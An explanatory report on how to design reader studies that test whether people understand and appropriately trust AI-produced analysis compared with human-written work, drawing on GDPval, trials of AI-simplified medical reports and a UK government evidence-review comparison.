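# Testing whether readers understand and rightly trust AI-produced analysis compared with human professional work

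## What a reader study measures and why accuracy and expert approval cannot replace it

A reader study is an experiment in which people read different versions of a text and researchers measure what the readers understood, how much they trusted it, or what they decided afterwards. The method has a new use now that AI systems can write the evidence reviews, patient letters, case summaries and news analysis that professionals used to write.

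Suppose a ministry of education has two versions of an evidence review, a document that gathers and summarizes the existing research on a question, in this case whether tutoring keeps pupils in school. One analyst wrote the human-only version without AI. Another produced the AI-assisted version by using a language model to search, extract and draft, and then editing the result. An AI-only version would be one that a model wrote and no person changed. Four hundred officials will read the review. Most of them have no research training, and a few will decide how to spend money after reading it. The ministry wants to know which version serves them better. The next section describes a similar, real comparison in the UK.

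The ministry could check both versions for errors, ask specialists which one they prefer, or give each version to some of the officials and find out what they know, believe and do afterwards. These methods differ in cost, but they also answer different questions, so a version can come out ahead on one and behind on another.

### Accuracy

In an accuracy check, a checker compares each claim in a text with the study behind it and marks the claim right or wrong. A reader study also needs this check, because researchers must know which claims are right before they can tell whether readers trust the right ones.

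An accuracy check does not test what readers understand. Suppose that tutoring cut the share of persistently absent pupils from 10% to 8%. The sentence "tutoring cut persistent absence by a fifth" is then true, but an official who takes it to mean twenty fewer absent pupils in every hundred overestimates the effect by a factor of ten. Writing "from 10 pupils in 100 to 8" instead would pass the same check and probably mislead fewer people. Placement also matters, because most officials will never reach a caveat on page 40, even if it is accurate.

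Error counts also do not show how much each error matters. A wrong year in a reference and a wrong sign on the main finding each count as one error, but only the second is likely to change what an official does.

### Expert preference

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests whose work experts prefer. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each based on work that a professional had produced. These professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and a typical task took about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, AI models received the same request and reference files and produced their own document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Other experts from the occupation then looked at the request and files and ranked the unlabelled pieces of work. A single comparison took them more than an hour on average.

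Each comparison ends in a win, a tie or a loss for the model. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, shows only wins by default, while OpenAI's usual headline figure combines wins and ties. On wins plus ties, the best model in the 2025 paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports much higher figures: 84.9% for GPT‑5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

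OpenAI has since moved to other measures. The July table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports scores from a variant, GDPval-AA v2, on the Elo scale, which rates competitors relative to one another and does not show the share of tasks on which a model matched a professional. GDPval was missing from the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor that uses longer workflows from real projects.

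On well-specified office tasks, the leading models' work is now usually comparable to a professional's. The ministry can conclude less from this than it might seem, mostly for reasons given in the original paper.

Experts there weighed structure, style, format and relevance along with correctness. They rated Claude Opus 4.1 highest overall, and it did especially well on document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on following instructions and calculating correctly. The experts' favorite was therefore not the model with the clearest strength in accuracy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons on plain text, against 46% on PDFs and 48% on slide presentations. Layout may have swayed the graders, though Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks came from different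 occupations and were of different kinds. In another experiment, they raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points with a prompt that made it check its work and inspect its page layouts. Because the prompt covered both correctness and appearance, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from appearance.

Experts also disagree with each other. Two experts judging the same pair reached the same verdict 71% of the time. The paper acknowledges that the blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned itself by name.

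A better panel or stricter blinding would fix some of these problems, but the experts would still read differently from the ministry's officials. A GDPval grader knows the field, has the reference files open and sees the rival versions together, while an official gets one version without the files and may be new to the subject. Graders who already know a specialist term may not notice that a document fails to define it. GDPval was built to measure what models can do, and none of its participants read a document as its eventual user and then answer questions about it. Expert judgement is still a sensible filter, because if specialists reject a review for ignoring half the evidence, the ministry can avoid the cost of testing it on readers.

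### What readers know, believe and do

The remaining question is how reading the analysis affects people. This question has several parts, and studies go wrong when they measure one part but present the result as evidence about another.

*Comprehension* is what a reader has correctly taken from the text. Researchers measure it with questions about the content that have right and wrong answers, which produce a comprehension score. *Perceived understanding* is the reader's own opinion of how well they understood. Researchers usually measure it with a rating scale, for example from 1 ("I understood nothing") to 7 ("I understood everything"). Ratings are easy to collect and show how the reading felt, but a reader who has misunderstood the text may still choose a 7, as might the official who thinks the figure is twenty fewer absent pupils per hundred.

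*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, describes *trust* as the attitude that a system will help its users in a situation of uncertainty. For a text, trust is the reader's belief that its claims are right and safe to act on. *Reliance* is behaviour, which here means acting on those claims. Trust and reliance do not always occur together. An official with a meeting in an hour may distrust a review but use its figures because nothing else is available, while another may trust the review but never act on it.

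Reliance is appropriate when people act on claims that are right and hold back from those that are wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong claims, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. Raees and Papangelis argue that a trust rating cannot show whether reliance is appropriate, because the rating is one overall impression and appropriateness has to be judged case by case. They add that when a source is nearly always right, a person who accepts everything from it will do well without judging anything. The same applies to documents. An official who believes every sentence of a review that is 95% correct will mostly hold true beliefs, but will also accept the 5% that is wrong.

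A person has *calibrated trust* in a machine when their trust matches what the machine is capable of. The idea comes from research on people who operate automated machinery, and the standard reference is John Lee and Katrina See's article *Trust in Automation* (2004). For a text, the natural equivalent of capability is how often its claims are right. If 80% of the claims in a review are correct, readers with calibrated trust are on average about 80% confident in them. Readers who are much more confident over-trust the review, and readers who are much less confident disregard good information. A later section gives the formulas.

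Researchers also look at *discrimination*, the ability to give true claims more confidence than false ones, because average confidence doesn't reveal it. Someone who is 80% sure of every claim in that review is well calibrated overall but has no discrimination.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) raises a serious objection to relying too heavily on calibration. Calibration presupposes that someone knows the correct answer and that the decision's goals and options are already fixed, and many real decisions meet neither condition. Researchers can check the claim that absence fell from 10% to 8% in a set of trials, but they have no correct answer against which to check "the ministry should fund tutoring", which depends on what else the money could do and what the ministry wants. An official could even be perfectly calibrated on every claim in a review that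 omits the option he or she would have chosen. The objection seems right, and it limits the measure to the checkable claims in a text. For the recommendation, a study has to look at how people reach their decisions.

### Better understood and worse calibrated

Comprehension and calibration can move in opposite directions. Suppose both versions of the ministry's review make the same ten claims, of which eight are right and two are wrong. The human-only version hedges the two wrong claims clumsily ("one small trial appears to suggest"). The AI-assisted version is smoother and states all ten in short, firm sentences. Officials answer one question per claim about what the review said, then say how likely they think each claim is to be true.

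| | Human-only version | AI-assisted version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are right | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average comprehension score | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average confidence in the eight right claims | 80% | 95% |
| Average confidence in the two wrong claims | 55% | 95% |
| Average confidence in all ten | 75% | 95% |
| Distance from the 80% that are right | 5 points too low | 15 points too high |

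Readers of the smoother version know more about what the review claimed, including its two false claims, because answers that faithfully report a false claim are marked correct on questions about the content. They also lack the doubt that protected the other group. An official who is 95% sure of a figure probably won't look it up before putting it in a budget, whereas one who is 55% sure might. The two versions would score equally on an accuracy check, and experts might well prefer the smoother one unless they caught the errors.

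The labels in this example are arbitrary, and a fluent human writer could produce the same effect. If all ten claims had been right, the extra confidence would have been an improvement. Average confidence of 95% would have been 5 points too low, while 75% would have been 25 points too low, so the smoother version would have done better on both counts. Whether a rise in trust is good depends on the accuracy of the text, so the ministry cannot use a study that reports only that "readers trusted the AI version more".

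### From averages to a finding

If the ministry runs this study and gets those comprehension scores, 6 against 7, it has to rule out some more ordinary explanations before attributing the extra point to the text.

An obvious possible explanation for a difference between the groups is that stronger readers happened to get the AI-assisted version. A computer therefore assigns each official a version at random, so that experience, interest and reading skill have no influence on who reads what. The two groups will still differ a little by chance, but not systematically, and statistical methods can account for that.

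How large a one-point gain is depends on how much officials' scores already vary. The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. Suppose the average is 6 and the standard deviation is 2 points. About two thirds of officials then score between 4 and 8, if the scores follow a bell curve, and a one-point gain is half a standard deviation. Researchers often report differences in standard deviations so that they can compare tests of different lengths.

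A confidence interval shows how much chance could have shifted the result. It is a range around the measured difference, calculated so that about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true difference if researchers repeated the study many times. With 200 officials in each group, the interval around the one-point gain runs from about 0.6 to 1.4 points, so the ministry can be fairly sure that the gain is real. With 20 in each group, it runs from about −0.3 to 2.3 points, so the true effect could be a large benefit, no benefit or even slight harm.

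Random assignment makes the two groups of readers alike, but not the two texts. If the human-only version is twice as long, or its author had a week less to work on it, the extra point may have little to do with AI.

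## Choosing the human text to compare with and making both versions fairly

A comparator is the human-written text that researchers compare with the AI text. The choice of comparator determines which question a reader study can answer, and recruiting more readers will not make up for a poor choice.

### Three possible comparators

After a patient has a brain scan, a radiologist studies the images and writes a report for the doctor who ordered the scan, in language meant for doctors. In many countries the patient can now read this report online, sometimes before the doctor has. A hospital that wants to send patients an AI-written explanation could compare it with three different human texts.

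The radiologist's original technical report is the easiest human text to obtain. If patients understand the AI version better, the hospital learns that rewriting the report is better than leaving it alone, but not that AI is good at rewriting, because a nurse with half an hour might have produced the same gain or a larger one.

A human version written for the same readers is a more demanding comparison. Both texts then have the same audience and purpose, so a difference between them reflects the quality of the writing. The result still depends on who wrote the human version, because a radiologist who has never written for patients is easier to outperform than a professional medical writer.

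The hospital could also compare the AI text with whatever a professional would produce with the same time and money, which sounds like the fairest option. What the professional could produce depends on whether a clinician checks the AI text. A model drafts an explanation in seconds, too little time for a person to write one, so if the hospital sends out the draft unchecked, the fair comparison is with the technical original alone. If a clinician has to spend five minutes checking each AI explanation, the fair comparison is with what a radiologist could write in those five minutes, perhaps three plain sentences at the top of the report. None of the studies in this section tested that second comparison, although it may be the choice that many hospitals face.

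Researchers who test AI on other kinds of work already set budgets this way. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, recruited 24 specialists and had at least two attempt each task within the same limits on time and computing power. The best human attempt then became the score to beat. That is a high bar, and a ministry that wants to know how AI compares with whichever analyst is free should use a typical attempt instead.

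The human comparison can also be too weak. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires researchers who include a human baseline to report at least how much time participants had, what resources they could use, and any signs of poor motivation. Rushed or unmotivated participants make human performance look worse than it is, and so does a doctor asked to write a patient letter at the end of a shift.

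The right comparator depends on what would happen without AI. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, argue that heavy workloads make it impractical for most radiologists to write a second version for patients. The original technical report is therefore a realistic comparator. The education ministry, however, already pays analysts to write evidence reviews for its officials, so a study comparing AI-written reviews with raw journal articles would be of little use to it.

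### Rewriting against no rewriting

Most medical studies start from texts written for doctors. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, a review of AI in health communication, includes 30 studies of turning medical information into patient-friendly text. Of these, 23 started from clinical documents: radiology reports in 13, pathology reports in five and hospital discharge summaries in five. The original document is then the obvious text to compare with the AI version, since it already exists and costs nothing.

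The largest body of evidence concerns radiology. A meta-analysis by Alabed and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* combined 38 studies in which language models rewrote radiology reports for patients. The raters included 387 lay readers and 121 clinicians. On a scale from 1 to 5, lay readers rated their understanding at an average of 4.04 for the rewritten reports and 2.16 for the originals, but these averages come from partly different sets of studies. In the ten studies where the same people rated both versions, the rewritten reports scored 2.00 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 2.46).

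The size of the gain varied widely between studies, but its direction was consistent. This is unsurprising, since patients are likely to find plain language easier than radiologists' language. Alabed and colleagues also express the gain as 87%, which is less informative than it sounds because the percentage depends on how the answers are numbered. If the same five answers were numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the ratings would rise from 1.16 to 3.04, a gain of 162%.

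Alabed and colleagues acknowledge that these figures measure perceived understanding, not comprehension. Readers who see both versions can also tell at once which is meant to be easier. Only two of the 38 studies randomly assigned patients to one version or the other.

The choice of comparator affects the error figures too. Checkers found at least one error in 7.2% of the AI-rewritten reports, counting wrong, missing and invented information. The rate for clinically significant errors was 0.9%, though this comes from just two studies. Checkers treated the original report as correct, so it could not contain an error by this measure. Radiologists who rewrote their reports for patients would also make mistakes, but the meta-analysis gives no error rate for them, so a hospital can't tell from it whether 7.2% is high or low.

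Three studies from 2026 tested comprehension with questions and again compared the AI version with the technical original. For *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (2026), Bert, Rosset and colleagues at the University of Turin invented a discharge letter for a patient with chronic lung disease. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrite it in simpler language, with clearer organization and explicit explanations, and used the output unedited. Among 341 adults recruited online, the median comprehension score was 4 out of 5 for the AI letter and 2 for the original. Among 791 medical and nursing students, who read longer versions and took a six-point test, the medians were 4 and 3.

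The main weakness is that the comparison used only one letter, which was invented. A real letter from another ward might be clearer or more confusing, and that would change the gain. The allocation was also weak, because participants got one version or the other depending on whether their age was odd or even. This probably did not distort the result much, since odd and even ages have little to do with reading skill. But anyone who knows the rule can predict who will get which letter, and Bert and colleagues concede that it protects less well against bias than random assignment. In the online study, people with a healthcare background were somewhat more common in the AI group, but the gain was still about 1.4 points after adjustment for this and other differences.

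Missing answers are a bigger worry, because 25.9% of the people assigned to a letter in the online study have no comprehension score. The researchers calculated that if every missing reader of the AI letter had scored 0 and every missing reader of the original had scored 5, the average gain of 1.52 points would become a loss of 0.17. That worst case is far-fetched, especially since almost equal shares of the two groups were missing. The gain is probably real, but its size is less certain than the medians suggest.

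Two details show how much the result depends on the human letter used for comparison. Readers of the AI letter were no better at finding the date of the follow-up appointment, and Bert and colleagues say this was probably because the original letter also stated it clearly. The gain was about 1.7 points for readers without a healthcare background but only 0.5 points for those with one, who are closer to the readers doctors write such letters for. This only hints at how the AI letter would compare with a human letter written for patients, because people with medical knowledge also have less to gain from any explanation.

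Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, covered more kinds of document. They had ChatGPT simplify five German documents: an MRI report, a CT report, a surgical report, a pathology report and a discharge summary. Each of 576 people read one version of one document, assigned at random. On average, readers of the simplified versions answered 82.2% of the comprehension questions correctly, against 62.2% for readers of the originals. The gain ranged from about 27 percentage points for the MRI report and the discharge summary to 10 points for the pathology report, where chance could explain the difference.

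This is better evidence than the Turin studies because the allocation was random and the gain appeared in several kinds of document. But there was only one text of each kind, so it is unclear whether pathology reports in general are hard to simplify or only this one was. Drop-out was also a problem, as only 439 of the 576 participants finished the comprehension questions (79% of those with a simplified text and 73% of those with an original).

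The gain was much smaller in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a trial that randomly assigned 803 people on an online work platform to read either a brain MRI report or a version simplified by ChatGPT. On a seven-point quiz, readers of the simplified report averaged 5.78 and readers of the original averaged 5.61. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.12 standard deviations. The gain in Turin was roughly one standard deviation, if scores there varied as much as the Turin researchers assumed when they planned their study.

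The small gain in Alarifi and colleagues' brain MRI trial may well be because its readers, most of whom had degrees, coped well with the original. They got 80% of the quiz right without any help, so the simplified report could not add much. Readers of the originals got 62% right in the German study, and their median score in the online Turin study was 2 out of 5. On a common scale, simplification raised scores by about 30 percentage points in Turin, 20 in the German study and 2 in the brain MRI trial. The model is unlikely to explain the smaller gain, because the brain MRI trial used ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which is much newer than the GPT-4 model in the Turin studies. The gains fit what one would expect if they depend mainly on how badly the original suits its readers, but this could be a coincidence, because there are only three studies and they differ in many ways.

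Some researchers have used human texts that were written for patients, though these are often too difficult. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 studies in which AI simplified leaflets and similar material. The researchers in these studies never asked lay people whether they understood the simplified versions. They relied on readability formulas, which measure things like sentence length, and on expert opinion.

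Reimann, Haug and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*. Google's Gemma 3 model simplified 64 reports from a German clinic for older people, and two specialist doctors simplified 32 each. Lay people aged 65 to 91, who did not know who had written which version, rated the AI versions 17.3 on a scale from 4 to 20 and the doctors' versions 15.0. So AI text can do well against human text with the same purpose, at least in readers' ratings. A later section covers other comparisons with human plain-language summaries, including some that tested comprehension.

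### Making both versions

Even with the right comparator, the way researchers produce the texts can bias a study toward one side. The human and the AI should work from the same brief, which states the reader, purpose, length and source documents. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and a group of family doctors identical written instructions to summarize a patient's record in about 100 words for a clinician to read before seeing the patient.

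Reimann and colleagues gave the model and the doctors the same blank template but set no length limit for the doctors. The doctors' versions averaged about 2,500 characters and the AI versions about 1,500, and expert reviewers found the doctors' versions more complete. Length did not clearly predict the lay readers' ratings in this study, but in general, without a length limit, a difference in how readers do might come from the length of the texts rather than from who wrote them. If readers do better with the AI text because it is shorter, a ministry could get the same benefit by asking its analysts to write less.

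Preparation matters as much as the brief. The model in the study by Reimann and colleagues received four worked examples of good simplifications, while the doctors saw none. Shemtob and colleagues prepared both sides. The doctors practised in workshops, and the researchers tried six prompts before choosing one. However, they tried the prompts on two of the 70 records later used in the study. It would have been cleaner to practise on other records, as Reimann and colleagues did. Neither the human writers nor the people who write the prompt should see the comprehension questions, because they may tailor their text to them.

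The effort put into the prompt should match the use that the study is meant to represent. Alarifi and colleagues wanted to imitate a patient who pastes a report into a chatbot, so they used the request "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" They chose it because ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both ranked it the most common of eight possible questions. The researchers recognize that these rankings are weak evidence of what patients type, but a simple request suits their purpose. A hospital that plans to spend weeks refining its prompt would need to test the refined version.

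A study also needs several human authors and several model outputs. With one author on each side, readers may just prefer the better writer. A model produces a somewhat different text each time it is given the same prompt, and people may vary more. In the study by Reimann and colleagues, the length of the doctors' versions varied more than six times as much as the length of the AI versions, even though there were only two doctors.

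The same researchers had a good idea for using this variation, which was to count the AI versions as comparable if they differed from the human ones by no more than the two doctors differed from each other. The execution was less convincing because the doctors had simplified different reports, so the gap between them reflects the reports as well as the writers. This comparison used a computer's estimate of how close each text stayed to the original in meaning, not how well anyone understood it. The same approach would work with comprehension scores if two or more people rewrote each document.

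Researchers should not pick the best output. Suppose the average scores that ten outputs from one prompt would produce on a ten-question test follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the ten will on average score about 0.8 points higher than a typical one. In the ministry's example, the AI-assisted version won by one point, so picking alone could account for most of that gain. A person who picks by eye won't always find the best text, so the real advantage is smaller, but readers of the published study can't know how much smaller.

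Stephan and colleagues generated ten simplifications of each document and selected one "representative" version for the readers. They report that all ten were complete, so they must have chosen on some other basis, which they do not explain. The doctors' reports went through no such selection. Drawing one of the ten at random would have avoided this problem, and showing different readers different outputs would have been better still. If staff will choose among several drafts in everyday use, that choice is part of the product, and the study should include it, count the hours it takes and allow the human authors a second attempt as well.

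For the same reason, a study should keep the first draft and the final text, and record the hours spent editing. The Turin letter was written by AI alone, but the result for an AI-assisted text also depends on the editor. Both versions should get the same rounds of review, because an experienced editor can greatly improve a poor draft, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Finally, researchers should state the exact model, the date, the settings, the full prompt and the cost. In the meta-analysis by Alabed and colleagues, clinicians rated the accuracy of GPT-4's rewritten reports at 4.77 out of 5 and that of the older GPT-3.5 at 4.09, so a result for "ChatGPT" could mean quite different things depending on the model. The Turin researchers collected their data in 2023. By the time they published in September 2026, OpenAI had retired the version they used, so nobody can now generate new letters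 with it. Other researchers can still use their prompt and letter in a new study with a current model, which is a good reason to publish such material in full. The cost should include licences and the time people spend learning the tool and checking its output.

### A comparison with one author on each side

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organization that advises governments, ran a comparison much closer to the ministry's choice (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*). In work for two UK government departments in early 2024, two of its junior researchers each reviewed the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One worked without AI. The other used Elicit and Consensus, two AI tools for finding studies, and the chatbots Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4 for screening, summarizing and drafting.

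BIT made the conditions as equal as it could. Both researchers had been there for about two years and had written evidence reviews before. They worked apart, with the same written briefing, search terms, criteria for including studies, templates and amount of protected time, though they could use more or less of it. They recorded these hours:

| Phase | Human-only | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidate studies | 23 | 16 |
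| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The AI-assisted review took 23% less time overall. Before revision, the researcher using AI had spent 36 fewer hours (36% less time), but the draft then needed almost nine hours more revision than the human-only one. Staff in the government departments judged the human-only first draft stronger. Several reviewers found the AI-assisted text stilted and repetitive, and one compared it to an undergraduate essay. A study would need to compare both the first drafts and the final texts to detect the difference in quality and the extra work that repaired it.

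Egan and colleagues judged the two final reviews similar in quality, but only four studies appeared in both, out of 20 in the human-only review and 22 in the AI-assisted one. Half of the studies in the AI-assisted review focused on the UK, compared with a fifth in the human-only review. However, eight of the AI-assisted review's studies dated from before 2010, compared with one in the human-only review.

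Each review described six ways in which technology affects growth, and Egan and colleagues matched four of them by theme. Passages on the same theme can still make different points. Under "cost barriers", the human-only review explained that larger firms can better absorb the high cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted review explained that new technology can lower costs and barriers to entry, particularly for smaller firms. An official who read the first might conclude that small firms need financial help, and one who read the second might conclude that technology is already helping them.

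AI may partly explain the small overlap in studies. When the researchers typed the same question into Google Scholar and Elicit, the first pages of results had no papers in common. But two people who both used Google Scholar might also have chosen different studies on such a broad topic. Without a second human-only review, nobody knows whether four shared studies is unusually few.

The same problem affects the hours. Suppose the time different researchers would need for this review without AI has a standard deviation of 20 hours. The gap between two researchers picked at random then has a standard deviation of about 28 hours, because both times vary. Even if AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the 27 hours BIT observed would arise about one time in three. With ten researchers on each side, the gap between the two averages would have a standard deviation of about 9 hours, and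 a 27-hour gap would be strong evidence. The figure of 20 hours is an assumption, and BIT could not have estimated the real figure from two researchers.

A design with one author on each side can show that a way of working is feasible, where the time goes and what kinds of mistakes occur. For instance, Claude wrongly reported that a study did not cover the UK, because the paper mentioned the country only in a footnote. But such a design cannot separate the effect of AI from the difference between two people. Egan and colleagues recognize this and call their work a case study. They also did not test any readers. The reviewers gave opinions on the drafts, knowing which one involved AI. It is still unknown whether officials learned more from one review than from the other.

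Egan and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise across many topics, or giving both researchers the same fixed set of papers. A fixed set would isolate the effect of AI on analysis and writing, but it would also exclude any benefit or harm from using AI to search. Alternatively, each author could write both with and without AI. The ministry could ask eight analysts to write on two topics, with half using AI for the first topic and the other half using it for the second. Each topic would then have four reviews of each kind. At BIT's pace, the 16 reviews would take about 1,700 hours, so the ministry would probably do better to try this with four-page briefings.

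*Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) covered more authors and documents than BIT, but nobody produced the same reviews without AI for comparison. In the pilot, which ran from October 2024 to April 2025, ten researchers used AI tools on 19 products for the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, mostly evidence reviews that take six days. The evidence consists of the researchers' own comments, of which 34% were positive, 20% negative and 46% mixed. The researchers considered the tools ideal for four of the 19 products and only superficially useful for 11.

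This sounds much less encouraging than BIT's result, but Avis and colleagues did not let the researchers use AI in the same way. The researchers could not upload documents, for legal and confidentiality reasons, and were told not to use AI to generate text for the reviews. BIT's researcher did both. Of the 36 hours that BIT saved before revision, 33 came from analysing papers and writing the synthesis, the stages that these rules would affect most, so it makes sense that Avis and colleagues found AI most useful for getting to know a topic. Reviews and pilots of this kind are both called "AI-assisted", but readers learn very little from that label without a list of what the tools did. Avis and colleagues also don't name their three tools, so others cannot check whether better versions now exist.

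Evaluations of newer tools also tend not to test readers. In *transforming rapid evidence assessments with artificial intelligence* (2025), the UK's Department for Business and Trade describes an app for producing evidence reviews and plans to use feedback to decide whether to roll it out more widely. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Literature Review Platforms at Task-Level Against Human-Led Baselines* covers ten commercial platforms, which reduced the time taken by 33% to 47% in an initial evaluation. In screening titles and abstracts, they found between 46% and 100% of the studies that human reviewers had included. This comparison treats the human reviews as correct, so a platform would be penalised for finding a relevant study that the humans had missed.

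Shemtob and colleagues' comparison of patient-record summaries avoids several of these problems. Seven family doctors invented 70 realistic records, and GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record each summarized it. Three other doctors then rated both summaries without being told which was which. The doctors' summaries averaged 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's averaged 7.00, though GPT-4's summary scored higher for 25 of the 70 records. With 70 records and seven human authors, one unusually good or bad writer could not have decided the result, as one could have at BIT.

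It also provides the human error rate that is missing from the radiology evidence. The raters pointed out 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'. They found that GPT-4 was less likely to leave out something important but more likely to include unnecessary detail. GPT-4 took a median of 16 seconds per summary, while the doctors took about seven minutes to read a record before they started writing.

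Although the labels were hidden, the raters correctly identified the author about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI could have influenced the scores in either direction. The raters were the same seven doctors who had written the records and the human summaries, and all were co-authors of the paper. Such summaries are intended for doctors like them, but the raters, like the GDPval graders, had the source material open, while a doctor between appointments would have only the summary. Nobody tested what such a doctor would know about the patient after reading it.

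## Writing a test of what readers understood

Researchers have to ask questions to find out what a doctor or an official knows after reading a summary, and the result depends heavily on the questions they choose. People can score well on a badly written test by remembering sentences they did not understand, and such a test can also favour one version of the text over the other.

### Remembering a text and understanding it

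The psychologist Walter Kintsch's model of comprehension, as Graesser and Zwaan summarize it, has three levels. The surface code is the exact wording, which readers usually keep only for the clause they have just read. The textbase is the meaning of what the text explicitly states. The situation model is the mental picture of what the text is about that the reader forms from the text and prior knowledge.

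In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson give the example of a passage explaining that blood can flow from the atria down into the ventricles because the walls between them have openings, called valves, that open in one direction like trapdoors. A reader might be able to recite this and say that it is about valves. But a reader who does not connect it with the heart's layout, with an upper and a lower chamber on each side, cannot draw correct conclusions about how the heart works.

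The same gap can occur when officials read the ministry's review of tutoring. Suppose the review states that tutoring cut persistent absence from 10 pupils in 100 to 8. The question "What was the rate after tutoring?" tests the textbase. "About how many fewer pupils would be persistently absent in a school of 600?" requires a situation model, because the answer, 12, is not in the text. A test needs both kinds of question, because officials may be able to repeat the rate without being able to apply it.

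### Writing the questions

Test writers should base the questions on the source material, which for the ministry means the studies behind the review. They list what an official must know (the size of the effect), infer (whether an effect found only in secondary-school trials would carry over to primary schools) and be able to do (estimate what a given budget would achieve). They should write the questions before they see either version, because otherwise they may borrow one version's phrasing or ask about whatever it emphasizes.

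Google researchers took this precaution in a large experiment on AI simplification (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*). They wrote two questions for each of 31 passages without seeing the simplified versions. This prevented them from favouring the AI text, but their questions could still echo the wording of the originals. The ministry's task is easier because neither of its versions is the source.

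People differ in their judgement of what matters. For *ReLay* (2026), Chan, Han and colleagues had GPT-4o draft ten questions on each of 119 medical reviews, and medical annotators picked four of the ten. On a shared set of ten reviews, the annotators' choices overlapped by only 41% before they discussed them. The ministry should therefore have several people agree on the list, including someone who knows what officials use reviews for.

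Every reader should answer the same questions, even if one version leaves out an answer, because omitting a fact the test covers is a fault in the text. Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, used this method to compare news passages with one human simplification and nine machine ones. Readers could also answer that the passage supported none of the options. Readers of the worst machine version got 21% of the questions right and marked 64% as unanswerable, mainly because the system had deleted so much. Readers of the originals got 78% right, and readers of the human simplifications got 77%.

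A drawback of the extra option is that readers also used it for 12% to 14% of the questions on the human-written texts, which were supposed to be answerable. A cleaner method is to use one fixed set of questions, have someone mark which answers each version contains, and report scores both with and without the questions whose answers are missing. That separates omission from unclear writing. It would matter a great deal for the two BIT reviews, which shared only four studies, because questions drawn from either review would penalise readers of the other.

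A handful of questions on one document is also too few. In Agrawal and Carpuat's study, the ranking of the versions became stable only with about 120 questions on 40 passages. The questions can be divided among participants, each of whom answered 18 in that study.

### Choosing a format

| Format | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Which pupils benefited most? | Readers can recognize or guess an answer they could not have produced |
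| Select all that apply | Which of these six findings does the review report? | Scores depend heavily on the marking rule |
| Free recall | Write down everything you remember. | People leave out things they know, and can repeat things they don't understand |
| Explaining back | Tell a colleague what tutoring does for attendance. | Favours articulate people and takes long to mark |
| Applied problem | How many fewer absent pupils in a school of 600? | Also tests arithmetic and background knowledge |

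Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark, but its value depends on the wrong options. In the question set that Agrawal and Carpuat used, one wrong option is a plausible misreading of the relevant passage, another draws on something else in the text, and the last has no support in the text. A reader's wrong answer therefore helps show how they went wrong. For three of the machine versions, readers chose the plausible misreading on 18 to 20 of 180 questions, compared with 11 for the originals, though chance could explain a gap that small.

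Good wrong options come from mistakes people really make, and language models are not reliable at inventing them. According to *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026), earlier research in mathematics found that models wrote valid wrong options but missed the misconceptions students held. The ministry could first ask 20 officials to answer in their own words, then use their errors ("twenty fewer absent pupils in every hundred") as wrong options in the main test.

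Select-all questions leave less room for lucky guesses, but the test writer has to decide how to score a partly correct answer. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) analysed reading tests taken by Norwegian schoolchildren and gave a mark only if every box was right. These questions were much harder than the others. Under that rule, a child who misses one correct box scores the same as one who understood nothing. Marking each box separately is more informative, but then random ticking earns about half the marks.

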